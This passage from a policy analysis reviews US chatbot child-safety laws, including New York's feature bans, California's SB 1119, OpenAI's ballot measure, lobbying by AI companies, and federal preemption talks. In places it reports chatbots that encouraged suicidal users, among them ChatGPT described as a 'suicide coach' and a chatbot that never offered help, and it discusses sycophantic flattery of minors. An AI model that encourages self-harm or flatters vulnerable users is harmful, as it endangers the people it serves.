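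The New York law calls everything on its list a "design feature", but many of the features are things a chatbot says, such as a compliment, a personal opinion or an unprompted question about feelings. If a 16-year-old asks which of two opening paragraphs is better, ChatGPT can presumably compare them but not present the answer as its own opinion. Unlike AB 1709's ban on autoplay, New York's list will require judges to read what a chatbot wrote. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that the law leaves unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

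The nearly unanimous final votes followed a good deal of bargaining. New York's bill originally let individuals sue, as a summary on BillTrack50 shows, but the law leaves enforcement to the attorney general, who can seek up to $25,000 per violation. In California, the June draft of SB 1119 allowed punitive damages and required yearly audits. According to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), families can recover only actual damages, and must show serious emotional distress if the harm was emotional. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue need no audit before 2032. McQue (2026) reports in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that industry was meanwhile seeking exemptions for some of its main products in several states.

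SB 1119 also seems to leave a six-month gap in protections for minors. It deletes SB 243's duties toward known minors, a change that would normally take effect on 1 January 2027, but its own safeguards for children start only on 1 July 2027. Unless another law covers those six months, California will have fewer chatbot rules for minors during that time than before, though the crisis protocol for all users remains.

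Other governments have mostly applied broader laws to chatbots. Britain's Online Safety Act covers chatbots that search the web, let users share content or produce pornography, but it may not cover those that only converse with a single user. Ministers promised in February 2026 to extend the act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots. The EU's AI Act requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI, and bans systems that exploit children's vulnerabilities in ways likely to cause significant harm. Since March 2026, Australian industry codes that the regulator eSafety enforces have required providers of companion chatbots to keep minors out of conversations that are sexual or encourage self-harm. None of the three relies much on alerting parents, which has become a leading idea in the United States.

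### From a message about self-harm to a parent

A company has to examine what a child writes to warn a parent in time. Its software must check every message, and usually the surrounding conversation, because a message like "I can't do this any more" may be about algebra. If the company doesn't know which users are children, it has to check everyone's messages. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701* (Public.Law) already requires AI companions to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts in users of any age, though they need only refer the user to a crisis service.

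The bills set different thresholds for how serious a danger must be to require a notice. The June draft of SB 1119 would have required notice to a linked parent within 12 hours of a substantial risk of any "covered harm", a term that includes financial loss and invasion of privacy. The final law applies only to a "credible and imminent threat" of suicide or self-harm. Another Senate bill, the CHAT Act 2.0, would require a notice whenever a minor expresses suicidal thoughts, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026). A lower threshold identifies more children in danger but leads to many more needless warnings.

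Suppose a chatbot has 10 million users under 18 and 1,000 of them are in imminent danger on a given day. These numbers are invented, but the real share in danger would also be small. Software that detects 90 percent of the 1,000 and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others would produce 900 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones. If trained reviewers then dismissed nine-tenths of the false alarms and kept all the correct ones, about 1,900 families would get a message, and nearly half of the messages would be correct. Many parents would accept those odds, since an unnecessary conversation about suicide does much less harm than a missed warning. But reviewers would also have read private conversations of almost 11,000 children in a day.

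Warning a parent can endanger some children, such as a boy who is suicidal because his father beats him or because his parents have found out that he is gay. SB 1119 therefore requires no notice if telling the parent would risk serious harm to the child. To apply that exception, the company has to know what the child's home is like, which may mean reading more of the conversation.

The legislators' press release lists notice to a parent among SB 1119's requirements, but under the bill's text, a company that sees an imminent threat can either notify a linked parent or give the child a direct route to a crisis line such as 988. The company must notify a parent only once it knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with the chatbot, and only where practicable. Had this law been in force in April 2025, OpenAI could have complied without contacting the Raines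 while Adam was alive. Giving companies this choice may be wise for children with violent parents, but it leaves parents with less protection than many of them probably think they have won.

After notifying a parent, or learning of a death or serious self-harm, the company must also preserve the relevant conversations for at least three years. This addresses a complaint from Garcia, who told a Senate hearing in September 2025 that Character.AI had refused to show her Sewell's last messages. The June draft would also have required the company to delete children's other chats within 48 hours by default. The final version stops the chatbot from drawing on old conversations by default but does not require the company to erase them.

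Users' personal disclosures to a chatbot can remain in storage after the company that collected them fails. TechSpot reported in November 2026 that 42 attorneys general had objected to the sale of users' chats in Character.AI's bankruptcy. The company announced in December that a buyer had won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to court approval. The buyer will receive adults' data but not minors' accounts or data.

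New York's law could make it harder to detect suicidal thoughts. It bars chatbots from giving minors features that use information about their mental health from an earlier session or from more than 12 hours before. Unlike California's rule on memory, it makes no exception for safety. If a girl describes a suicide plan on Monday and on Tuesday writes only that she feels calm, the second message is alarming mainly because of the first. An older New York law still requires companies to detect suicidal thoughts, so a court might let a company use the earlier message for that purpose. The *Veto Request on NY S 9051 A 10379* (2026) from CCIA, a trade association for large technology companies, argued that the bill conflicted with the older law.

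This monitoring resembles the European Commission's plan for scanning private messages, especially the search for grooming, because in both cases software has to interpret what people write and sometimes reports its findings to an outsider. The main difference is that a chatbot has to process a message in order to answer it, so the company usually needs no new access and breaks no encryption between two people. Warnings also go to a parent rather than the police, and SB 1119 requires the company to tell the child that this may happen.

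The difference is smaller for services that store conversations in a form the company cannot read, such as Lumo, a chatbot from the Swiss company Proton. A company that offered such storage to teenagers would struggle to preserve their conversations "in a usable and exportable form", as SB 1119 requires, and might have to choose between reading teenagers' chats and excluding teenagers from the service. California legislators have so far narrowed the list of targets from several kinds of harm to one, despite fears that it would grow.

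### Adults, workplaces and catastrophes

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists eight cases in which people blamed a chatbot for contributing to self-harm or violence. Three involve adults, including a 23-year-old in Texas who received encouraging messages from ChatGPT for four hours before his suicide. SB 1119 would have given him little protection, because its main safeguards apply to adults only if a company chooses to treat all its users as children. The older duties in SB 243 and New York's Section 1701 would have covered him, but they don't require companies to warn anyone else.

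A rule against flattery shows how child-safety framing shapes these laws. Both states restrict flattery only for minors, although the experiments on its effects tested adults. Oakland Privacy, a civil-liberties group, asked California's legislators to apply SB 1119 to everyone. The legislators may have had legal reasons not to, since courts accept more limits on what children may see. One defense of the bill in the committee's analysis is that a human adult who addressed a child in the same way would probably face prosecution or a lawsuit, which is true of sexual messages but not of excessive praise.

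Chatbot laws for minors address danger to the user more than danger to other people. In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. OpenAI had banned the attacker's account eight months earlier over posts about gun violence but had not told the police, and the attacker had opened another account. SB 1119 prohibits chatbots from encouraging a child to hurt others, but its duty to act on an imminent threat covers only self-harm and does not apply to 18-year-old users.

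Both states also exempt chatbots that employers provide for their staff, so these laws don't protect a 17-year-old trainee who uses one at work. The laws don't address AI that could help make a weapon or escape its developer's control. California and New York regulate those risks in separate laws, which passed by narrower majorities.

### Objections and answers

EFF and ITIF both oppose federal chatbot bills in the name of family choice, but they disagree about what that choice requires. Writing for EFF, Mullin (2026) argues in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* that Congress would be using prescribed parental controls to dictate how teenagers use AI. ITIF's Ambrose calls the same bill flawed but right to let parents set time limits and turn off notifications. The two groups disagree partly about who speaks for a teenager, because a control that lets parents decide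 instead of the state can still leave a 17-year-old with no say.

ITIF's stronger objection is to the GUARD Act. ITIF's *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026) argues that a ban for all minors ignores differences between 13- and 16-year-olds, and even among 16-year-olds. It also objects that the amended bill leaves state laws in place, so companies would still face different rules in different states. ITIF receives money from technology companies, which would gain from a single lenient standard, but this funding does not refute the argument about age.

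The Raines answer that parents cannot supervise what they do not know about. Matthew Raine told senators in 2025 that ChatGPT had gone from homework helper to confidant to "suicide coach". A parent who has seen only the homework help has no reason to look for a settings menu. SB 1119 addresses this by turning the limits on by default, so a parent has to act to loosen them. The Raines called the law "a serious and much needed step forward".

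Defaults do not help if a child claims to be an adult, but the two sides are closer on this problem than they sound. Ambrose opposes checking every user's age but wants phones and computers to send apps a signal when the user is a child. California's device signal is similar, but sends an age bracket for everyone. Ambrose also accepts that lawmakers should address conversations about suicide, but rejects time limits and rules against sycophancy. This position fits the evidence fairly well, since there is more evidence that chatbots have encouraged self-harm than that a two-hour limit would help.

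Sponsors often defend the broader rules by pointing to social media. The California senator Steve Padilla, an author of SB 1119, wants to "prevent another repeat of the social media disaster". On this view, waiting for controlled trials would expose a generation of children to possible harm in the meantime. The argument is reasonable for rules that impose little burden and are easy to reverse, such as a default that parents can change. It is weaker for a national ban on companion chatbots, because legislators seldom repeal child-protection laws and a ban would leave fewer young users to study.

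New York's business groups objected more to the breadth of the rules than to their aim. The Business Council said in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that an earlier draft would in effect shut minors out of tools for study and research. Supporters replied in Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) that the bill, which its sponsors wrote with the state's attorney general, bans only unsafe features. A company could comply by giving teenagers a chatbot without those features, though excluding them might be cheaper. CCIA proposed protecting only children under 13, to preserve teenagers' access to information. Such a law would not have covered Sewell Setzer, who was 14, or Adam Raine, who was 16.

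## AI companies as funders and drafters of child-safety rules

New York passed its chatbot law over the objections of a trade association for large technology companies. In California, OpenAI helped write similar rules and promised money to help pass them. Google and Meta have also promoted child-safety bills, and each company has favoured wording that suits its own products.

### Two ballot measures become one

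OpenAI began as an opponent. Like other technology groups, it lobbied against AB 1064, the stricter of California's two 2025 chatbot bills, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. Common Sense Media, the children's media group, co-sponsored the bill. The original version would also have required developers to classify their systems by the harm they might do to children and to get parents' written consent before training a model on a child's data, according to Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025). Legislators removed these provisions, but Governor Newsom still vetoed the bill. Common Sense Media blamed the industry in a statement titled *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation*.

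In California, anyone who collects enough signatures can put a proposed law to the voters. A week after the veto, Common Sense Media filed a ballot measure that reused much of the bill's language, according to MultiState's *California's AI Chatbot Battle Moves to the Ballot Box*. In December 2025, OpenAI filed a rival measure that largely repeated SB 243, the milder law Newsom had signed. Under the terms of both measures, the one with more votes would win, the nonprofit news site CalMatters reported. OpenAI's measure, which critics called manipulative, would have changed little on its own but could have cancelled Common Sense Media's.

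On 9 January 2026 the two sponsors, OpenAI and Common Sense Media, announced a single measure, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. It left out Common Sense Media's proposed bans on students' smartphones in schools and on minors using chatbots capable of erotic talk, as well as its proposed right for families to sue over violations. In return, OpenAI accepted age estimation, yearly risk assessments and independent audits, none of which SB 243 required.

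The sponsors were fairly open about their motives. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, told reporters that Common Sense Media had credibility with parents and lawmakers, and that trust mattered for the company's "societal license to be able to operate". Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure* reports that he also hoped the measure would become a model for other states. James Steyer, Common Sense Media's founder, said he would rather the legislature passed something similar, which would save the cost of a campaign. That cost could have been high, since Uber, Lyft and other companies spent $200 million on a successful California ballot measure about gig workers in 2020.

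### What OpenAI gained and conceded

Readers can compare the text of the measure, Bell, McAndrews & Hiltachk's *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* (2026), with the vetoed bill and with SB 1119, the law California eventually adopted.

| Subject | AB 1064 (vetoed) | Joint ballot measure | SB 1119 (signed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products covered | Companion chatbots | Most consumer chatbots | Companion chatbots |
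| Companions for minors | Barred if they could foreseeably cause listed harms | Allowed with safeguards | Allowed with safeguards |
| Who enforces the new duties | Attorney general and families | Attorney general only | Public prosecutors, and families for some duties |
| Audits | None | Every year | By 2029, then every two years |
| Warning to a linked parent | None | Default if there is a material risk of severe harm | One of two options when a threat is imminent |
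| Later amendment by legislators | Simple majority | Two-thirds of each house | Simple majority |

OpenAI's clearest gain was on liability. Under the measure, families could not have sued over the new duties, and no one could have used a breach of them as the basis for a claim under California's unfair competition law, which city and county prosecutors often rely on. The attorney general could have sought up to $1,000 per violation, or $10,000 for wilful misconduct or false information. The measure had no rule for counting violations. If a safeguard was missing for 100,000 children, a court could have counted one violation per child, for a maximum of $100 million, or a single violation, for a maximum of $1,000.

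In a letter to legislators, two groups that had sponsored other California technology laws, the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy (CITED) and Tech Oversight California, said the measure would exempt AI companies from existing consumer protections, according to LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates*. This was an exaggeration, because the measure kept the right to sue over SB 243's duties and let a child or parent bring an individual claim under other state laws. A lawsuit like the Raines' could still have gone ahead, but the clause preserving these claims expressly excluded class actions.

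The groups' objection to the definition of harm was better supported. The measure required companies to assess and reduce risks of "severe harm", which it defined as significant physical injury from suicide, self-harm or threats of violence. A company would not have had to assess whether its chatbot made children depressed, unless it could foresee that they would be physically hurt. Separate clauses covered eating disorders, explicit sexual content and emotional dependence, so the definition narrowed only part of the measure.

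The measure's text was weaker than its publicity in two places. Common Sense Media (2026) said the measure would stop AI systems from simulating romantic relationships with children, but the text covered romantic role-play only if it was sexually explicit, told the child to do something sexually explicit, or materially interfered with real-world relationships. SB 1119 covers romantic role-play in general.

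Common Sense Media also said the measure would prohibit advertising targeted at children. But the measure used the definition of targeted advertising in California's privacy law, which covers only advertising based on a person's activity on other companies' services, so OpenAI could apparently have used a child's chats to choose advertisements within ChatGPT. A week after the announcement, OpenAI said it would start testing advertisements there, though not for users under 18. SB 1119 closes this gap by banning advertisements to children that use personal information from their chats.

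On other points the company's measure was stricter than the final law. It would have required audits twice as often. It would also have required companies to alert a linked parent by default when a child was at material risk of severe harm, unless they had reason to think the alert would not be in the child's interest. SB 1119 makes such alerts optional. Both texts keep the full audit reports confidential, so parents will see only general findings.

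The measure also stated that nothing in it required a company to weaken its encryption. This clause protected OpenAI from orders to do so, but privacy groups have asked legislators for similar clauses.

John Bennett, CITED's director, thought OpenAI mainly wanted to make the law hard to change. Senator Padilla, who wrote SB 243, made a similar objection, but he mistakenly believed the measure would amend the state constitution rather than an ordinary statute. California's legislature normally cannot change a law passed by voters without their approval, so the clause allowing amendments by a two-thirds vote loosened the usual rule. SB 1119 later passed both houses with more than two-thirds. The measure also set a stricter condition, that any amendment had to further its purposes, which would have given companies an argument in court against changes they disliked.

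### The coalition and its recruits

In January the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had pledged $10 million to promote the measure. Three OpenAI lawyers had formed a campaign committee on 8 January, according to Mysterium VPN, a privacy software company that summarized the San Francisco Standard's reporting. The next month, the committee's coalition began recruiting child-safety groups in emails describing the initiative as "sponsored by Common Sense". When the coalition launched publicly on 17 March, neither its homepage nor its member list mentioned OpenAI.

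Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI*, which also relies on the Standard, reports that OpenAI was the coalition's only source of money and that several supporters had not known this. One nonprofit leader described "a very grimy feeling" and called the emails misleading. At least two groups left. The Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *OpenAI Joins Coalition to Help Keep Kids Safe When Using Artificial Intelligence* quotes a local television station's report that OpenAI was "joining forces" with the coalition, which made OpenAI look like a new member rather than the funder.

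OpenAI had publicly announced its support for the measure with Common Sense Media in January, but the recruits did not know who had founded and paid for the group asking for their names. That matters because legislators learn something from the support of independent charities that they do not learn from a company's endorsement. OpenAI did not answer Gizmodo's questions about this.

Gizmodo also pointed out that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, heads another company that sells age verification. The text offers little support for the suspicion that this company stood to gain, because it let chatbot companies estimate ages with their own software, which OpenAI already had, or accept a signal from the phone.

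In March a coalition of child-safety and civil-society groups, including the privacy group EPIC (2026), asked OpenAI to withdraw the measure completely. In their letter, the groups noted that at least seven families had sued OpenAI over suicides and psychiatric hospitalisations, and wrote that "a company with this record does not get to write the rules". EPIC has itself written a model chatbot bill. Advocacy groups and companies both often draft bills, so the objection is mainly to a company drafting the rules for harms that families accuse it of causing.

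By then the sponsors had stopped campaigning for signatures. Common Sense Media had met its critics in February, and the sponsors then put the measure on hold and turned to the legislature, according to Wikiwand's *Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition*. The critics still had reason to want a formal withdrawal, because a ballot measure can be useful to its sponsors even if nobody votes on it. In 2018, for example, the property developer Alastair Mactaggart withdrew a privacy measure from the California ballot after the legislature passed a privacy law he could accept.

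### OpenAI and the last amendments to SB 1119

Padilla introduced SB 1119 in February 2026. OpenAI wanted changes to it, and so did the California Chamber of Commerce, the state's main business lobby. In *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026), the Chamber opposed the spring version unless legislators amended it, but called it "an important step in the right direction". The Chamber also complained about the ballot measures, which would have limited the legislature's role. Business lobbyists, like the child-safety groups, had no say in a text that OpenAI and Common Sense Media negotiated between themselves.

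LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026) shows that the Assembly amended the bill on 17 August and again on 28 August, three days before the final vote. The second set of amendments narrowed the situations in which families could sue. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom* cites a Politico report that Altman had tried to speak to Newsom that week. A person familiar with the matter denied that the two had spoken directly.

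OpenAI's *Senate Bill 1119 (Padilla, Wicks, Bauer-Kahan)* (2026), a letter urging Newsom to sign the bill, is also dated 28 August. The timing suggests that the amendments secured the company's support, or at least removed its remaining doubts, but it does not show that OpenAI asked for them. Other companies also wanted fewer lawsuits, and Buffy Wicks, one of the bill's authors, said she and her co-authors had negotiated with stakeholders for months.

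Even after the amendments, families can sue if a company breaks the rules on crisis referrals, notice to parents, default settings or harmful outputs, which they could not do under the January measure. They still cannot sue over a missed audit or an incomplete risk assessment, though a family would struggle to show that either had injured a child.

Supporting the law was easier for OpenAI partly because it had already built much of what the law requires. Ten days before its letter, it had launched ChatGPT for Teens, which automatically applies extra safeguards to users it estimates to be under 18. In *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety*, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president for global policy, also praised legislators for preserving "responsible uses" of ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, arguing that memory helps the software to recognise worrying patterns.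 This is a fair point about safety, but memory also gives users a reason to stay with the same chatbot.

### Google and the state chatbot bills

Google has worked in states where no ballot measure was pending. In March 2026 Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* compared chatbot bills in Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska with a law that Oregon had just passed. The bills had much the same structure as Oregon's law, but they differed from it in three respects:

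- Five of the six exempted chatbots housed within another service. The exception was Georgia's.
- They limited how victims could sue, and the most restrictive left enforcement entirely to the attorney general.
- They applied the rules for minors only in carefully defined cases. Hawaii's required "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty" that the user was a minor, and Arizona's covered only account holders.

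The exemption for chatbots inside other services could benefit Google, which has put Gemini into many of its products, and Meta, whose chatbot appears in Instagram and WhatsApp. It would do much less for OpenAI or Character.AI, whose chatbots are mostly separate apps. Child protection does not explain the distinction, since a child who talks to a chatbot within a messaging app is not obviously safer than one who opens a separate app.

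Google publicly supported the bills in Arizona, Hawaii and Nebraska, and its representative proposed changes to the text at a hearing in Hawaii. McQue later reported that Google was helping to write such laws. Tech Oversight's *OpenAI's Mass Shooter Problem, Colorado Passes Big Tech's Chatbot Bill* says that Google's lobbyists wrote Colorado's bill, but the group campaigns against the large technology companies. The similar wording is strong evidence that the six bills had a common source, but it does not show who added the exemptions. Neither Google nor the sponsors answered Transformer's questions about them.

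Koustubh Bagchi of Chamber of Progress, a trade group that counts Google and OpenAI among its members, said he had seen no model bill. He said Google discussed one provision at a time with legislators and was "consistent on what they want to see". Some safety advocates objected that the rules on knowledge of a user's age would let companies ignore users who were probably minors. Chamber of Progress had the opposite objection, that Hawaii's rules could force companies to check ages or collect too much data about users. Age checks do burden adults, so the group's argument is serious, but it does not address the exemption for chatbots inside other services.

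Bereaved parents opposed Colorado's chatbot bill. Cynthia Montoya's 13-year-old daughter, Juliana, died by suicide in November 2023 after using Character.AI. In the Kiowa County Press article *Parents say Colorado chatbot bill wouldn’t do enough to protect kids*, Montoya said Juliana had told a chatbot more than 52 times that she wanted to take her life, and it never offered help. The state senate passed the bill 24 to 11, a narrow margin for a child-safety measure. Legislators who voted no could cite the parents, much as opponents of the KIDS Act could cite child-protection campaigners.

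Yandle and Smith's distinctions help compare the coalitions in California and Colorado. In California, a company and a moral campaigner supported the same text, and the company promised to pay to promote it. In Colorado, many of the campaigners opposed the bill, so its industry supporters had to make the moral argument themselves.

### Meta and age checks in app stores

Since November 2023, Meta has publicly called for laws requiring app stores, such as Apple's and Google's, rather than individual apps to get a parent's approval before a minor downloads an app. Utah became the first state to pass such a law in March 2025, and Texas and Louisiana followed within months. Meta, Snap and X praised the Utah law in a joint statement, saying that parents wanted to manage their children's apps in one place.

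Bloomberg reported in July 2025 that Meta was helping to fund the Digital Childhood Alliance, a coalition of mostly conservative groups that campaigns for these laws. The alliance's director had told a Louisiana committee that it received money from technology companies, but would not name them. Apple and Google fought the bills. Google accused Meta of trying to offload its responsibilities, and a trade group that gets much of its money from Apple ran advertisements against the Texas bill.

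Meta's argument for app-store age checks has some merit, because a user who proves their age once does not have to send documents to 40 different apps, any of which might lose them. But the checks also move cost and legal risk from Meta to its competitors, and they cannot identify who is using a shared phone. They would not make Instagram's recommendations safer, so supporters who also want a duty of care have to win it separately.

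The companies are sometimes on the same side. Google, Meta and OpenAI all supported California's Digital Age Assurance Act, which created the state's device-based age signal. Each company can use the signal at little cost.

### Donations and lobbying records

Attorneys general have become the main enforcers of chatbot rules, and AI companies give money to the associations that help elect them. *AI Companies Are Funding the AGs Investigating Them* (Moore, 2026) reports, based on the associations' tax filings, that OpenAI, Google, Meta, Amazon and other AI developers had given them more than $2 million since the start of 2025. Between April and June 2026, Google gave the Democratic and Republican associations $250,000 each, Meta gave them $200,000 each, and Amazon gave them $125,000 each. By then, OpenAI had given the Democratic association $200,000 and the Republican association $75,000, in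 several instalments. Anthropic gave the Republican association $250,000 in May.

Equal gifts to both parties suggest that a company wants access to whoever holds the office. The gifts have not stopped attorneys general from pursuing the companies. In June 2026 Florida's Republican attorney general sued OpenAI, accusing it of concealing risks to children, and a group led by New York's Democratic attorney general demanded documents about its treatment of minors. California's attorney general was already investigating xAI over Grok when xAI gave $25,000 to the Democratic association. Moore also found that the gifts from Meta and Amazon resembled those of earlier years, so much of this spending may be unrelated to chatbots. The filings cannot show whether an attorney general ever decided not to sue.

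Federal lobbying reports don't show how much Meta or OpenAI spent on lobbying about child safety. Meta's reports for 2025 add up to about $26 million and OpenAI's to about $3 million, but these totals cover lobbying on everything from taxes to data centres.

California requires ballot committees to report their donors and to name the largest ones in advertising, so OpenAI's money would eventually have appeared in the state's records, though probably not before the charities had to answer their emails. The $10 million pledge is also a poor guide to what OpenAI spent, since the company stopped collecting signatures early on.

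Some campaigns leave little public record. In 2025 Google took no official position on AB 566, a California privacy bill, but emailed small businesses encouraging them to oppose it. A petition against the bill came from the Connected Commerce Council, which Google helps to fund. The Markup's *Google wasn't against this privacy bill officially* (2025) reports that the bill's author, Josh Lowenthal, learned of Google's emails only when a journalist asked about them. AB 566 was not a child-safety bill, but the same method would work for one. Legislative records also don't show who wrote a clause. If a lobbyist hands a legislator a complete bill, the bill's history will list only the legislator.

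### Capture, compromise or a preference for one rule

One explanation of the California case is capture, in which OpenAI used a respected charity's name to get rules that protected the company more than they protected children. The restrictions on lawsuits, the narrow definition of harm and the undisclosed funding of the coalition fit this explanation. The outcome fits it less well, because OpenAI ended up supporting a law that restored families' right to sue and went further than its own measure on romance, flattery and advertising.

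The deal may also have been an honest compromise. Common Sense Media had just lost a bill to a veto and faced an opponent that could afford an expensive campaign. The group gave up a ban and a right to sue, and obtained audits and age estimation that OpenAI's first measure had lacked. Steyer said he would use any available route to protect children, and Common Sense Media answered its critics by calling the measure the strongest of its kind in the country. That claim was defensible in January 2026, when few states had passed any chatbot law. Bennett objected to how the deal was made, because Common Sense Media had negotiated without the groups that had campaigned with it for AB 1064 and had offered concessions before legislators asked for any.

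A preference for one predictable rule explains more of what OpenAI did than capture does. A company that already estimates ages and offers parental controls loses little if the law requires them, and it gains if competitors have to build them too. This would explain Lehane's hope that other states would copy the measure, and OpenAI's later support of a stricter law. It would also explain the restrictions on lawsuits, because juries are unpredictable, but capture would explain those restrictions equally well.

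The drafts that OpenAI and Common Sense Media exchanged before 8 January would show who proposed each concession and what the other side got for it. The written requests behind the amendments of 28 August would also help, but neither set of documents is public. OpenAI's behaviour in other states is easier to observe. If it mainly wants a uniform rule, it should be willing to accept a right to sue like California's in other states, even where no ballot measure or strict bill threatens it. A similar test for Google would be whether it supports a chatbot bill that covers Gemini inside its other products.

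OpenAI may seek changes to California's SB 1119 before the law's safeguards for children take effect in July 2027. In its letter to Newsom, the company said it looked forward to "opportunities to improve key provisions" as the state implements the law. Legislators can now amend it by a simple majority.

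## Trading child protections for limits on state AI laws

Congress could override California's SB 1119. Since 2025 the Trump administration and many technology companies have wanted a federal law that displaces state AI laws, arguing that developers cannot follow 50 sets of rules. Child safety has been their main obstacle because many of the laws they want to displace protect minors. Republican states such as Utah, Texas and Tennessee have passed some of them, so a general ban on state AI laws divides Republicans.

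An ordinary bill also needs 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to overcome a filibuster, so supporters of preemption need Democratic votes. Child-safety bills were an obvious thing to offer in exchange because they are among the few measures that many senators of both parties want but have failed to get through the House.

### The ten-year moratorium of 2025

In May 2025 House Republicans added a clause to a large budget bill that would bar states from enforcing laws on AI models, AI systems and automated decisions for ten years. The clause exempted laws that treated AI like any other technology, but had no exception for child safety. The House passed the bill 215 to 214. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who voted for it, later said she had not known the clause was there.

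The Senate can pass a budget bill by a simple majority, but only if each clause mainly concerns federal money. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore rewrote the ban so that states would have to stop enforcing their AI laws to get a share of $500 million for broadband and AI infrastructure. Forty attorneys general and 17 Republican governors opposed the ban. So did Senator Marsha Blackburn, whose state, Tennessee, had passed a law in 2024 to protect musicians from AI imitations of their voices.

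On 29 June Cruz and Blackburn compromised on a five-year pause that would exempt state laws on children's online safety, CSAM and the use of a person's voice or likeness. But an exempt law could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. This condition could have undone the exemption. A law on companion chatbots, for example, places its whole burden on AI, so a company could have asked a court to find that burden undue.

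Blackburn withdrew from the deal the next day, after child-safety groups and others attacked it. She said that until Congress passed laws such as the Kids Online Safety Act, "we can't block states from making laws that protect their citizens". She was thus already making federal protections a condition for limiting state laws.

Early on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, with only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voting to keep it. The margin exaggerates the opposition, since Cruz himself voted for removal. Once Blackburn had withdrawn her support, the moratorium was probably going to fail, and its supporters had little to gain from a recorded vote to keep it, which an opponent could describe as a vote against protecting children.

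### The executive order's exception

Supporters tried to add preemption to the annual defence bill that autumn and failed again. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. The Commerce Department was to list the state laws it considered onerous, and states with laws on the list could lose some broadband money. Trump also directed White House advisers to draft a federal law overriding state AI laws, except those on child safety, data centres and state governments' own use of AI.

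The child-safety exception applied only to that proposed law and did not bar the task force from suing over a state's chatbot rules. A version of the order leaked in November had no such exception, so the White House apparently added it in response to critics, though the drafts do not show which ones.

Cancelling a state law takes an act of Congress or a court ruling, so an order to federal agencies cannot do it. Techdirt's *Trump Pretends To Block State AI Laws; Media Pretends That’s Legal* (2025) criticised news outlets for reporting that Trump had blocked the states. Six months later, states were increasingly regulating AI anyway, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

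The White House also lobbied legislatures, telling Utah's in February 2026 that a bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, was "unfixable". The bill would have required large AI developers to publish plans for protecting children and for managing catastrophic risks. Adding child protection to a frontier-safety bill was evidently not enough to stop the administration from opposing it.

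### The offer of June 2026

By then Blackburn was working on her own AI framework. It included age verification and would require chatbots to remind users that they are not human, according to IAPP's *US Sen. Blackburn proposes AI framework to protect children, copyrights*. In June 2026 she led talks with the White House on a package under which, Stan reported, Congress would block state AI regulation for three years and, in return, pass the Kids Online Safety Act, the NO FAKES Act and age verification. The NO FAKES Act would give people a property right in their voice and likeness, close to what Tennessee's musicians had wanted in 2025.

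The White House and Blackburn each had something the other needed. House Republican leaders had left the Kids Online Safety Act without a vote in 2024, and the White House could press them to hold one if it wanted the bill. Blackburn had defeated the previous attempt at preemption, so her support would reassure other senators. The exchange also looked favourable to child-safety campaigners, because the block on state AI laws would expire after three years and the new federal protections presumably would not. But AI could change a great deal in that time, and a later Congress could extend the block.

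It was never clear which state laws the package would displace. Stan described a block on state AI regulation in general. Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026) reported that it would cover only some subjects, and Axios' *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety* (2026) also referred to "some state AI laws". A draft federal bill from the same month had the same three-year limit but applied it to state laws on AI development, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). By mid-July the negotiators seemed to be considering a much milder clause that would displace only state laws that directly interfered with federal ones (The Daily Signal's *If Congress Wants One National Standard for Online Child Safety* (2026)).

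### How a federal law can spare state child-safety laws

Congress can block state AI laws in general but exempt those on child safety, as the 2025 compromise did. Judges then have to decide which laws are about child safety, which can be hard. California's SB 243, for example, requires break reminders for minors but a crisis protocol for users of any age, so a company could argue that the exemption covers only the reminders. The exemption would also give state legislators a reason to write new AI laws for minors only, even where adults face the same danger.

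Alternatively, Congress can leave state laws alone unless they conflict with the federal one. The Congressional Research Service's *The House Passes the KIDS Act* (2026) explains that courts find a conflict when a company cannot obey both laws, or when the state law stands in the way of what Congress intended. For example, if federal law required gaming companies to limit children's spending, a state could not forbid those limits, but it could give parents further controls.

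Many bills add that states may give minors "greater protection", which makes the federal law a minimum standard. But that phrase is open to dispute. New York limits what a chatbot can remember about a teenager's mental health to protect privacy, while California allows chatbots to remember it for safety reasons. If Congress set its own limit on memory, a court might have to decide which state's rule protects a child more.

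### The package the House passed

An earlier House version of the Kids Online Safety Act had much broader preemption and would have displaced any state law that "relates to" its provisions, even if the two did not conflict. The National Association of Attorneys General (2026) published a letter warning that this would limit states' ability to deal with new online harms. In March 2026 the Energy and Commerce Committee approved the KIDS Act, the package containing that bill, by 28 to 24. Every Democrat voted against it, and Democrats objected that it would stop states from passing stronger laws (Axios' *House GOP advances kids' online safety package* (2026)).

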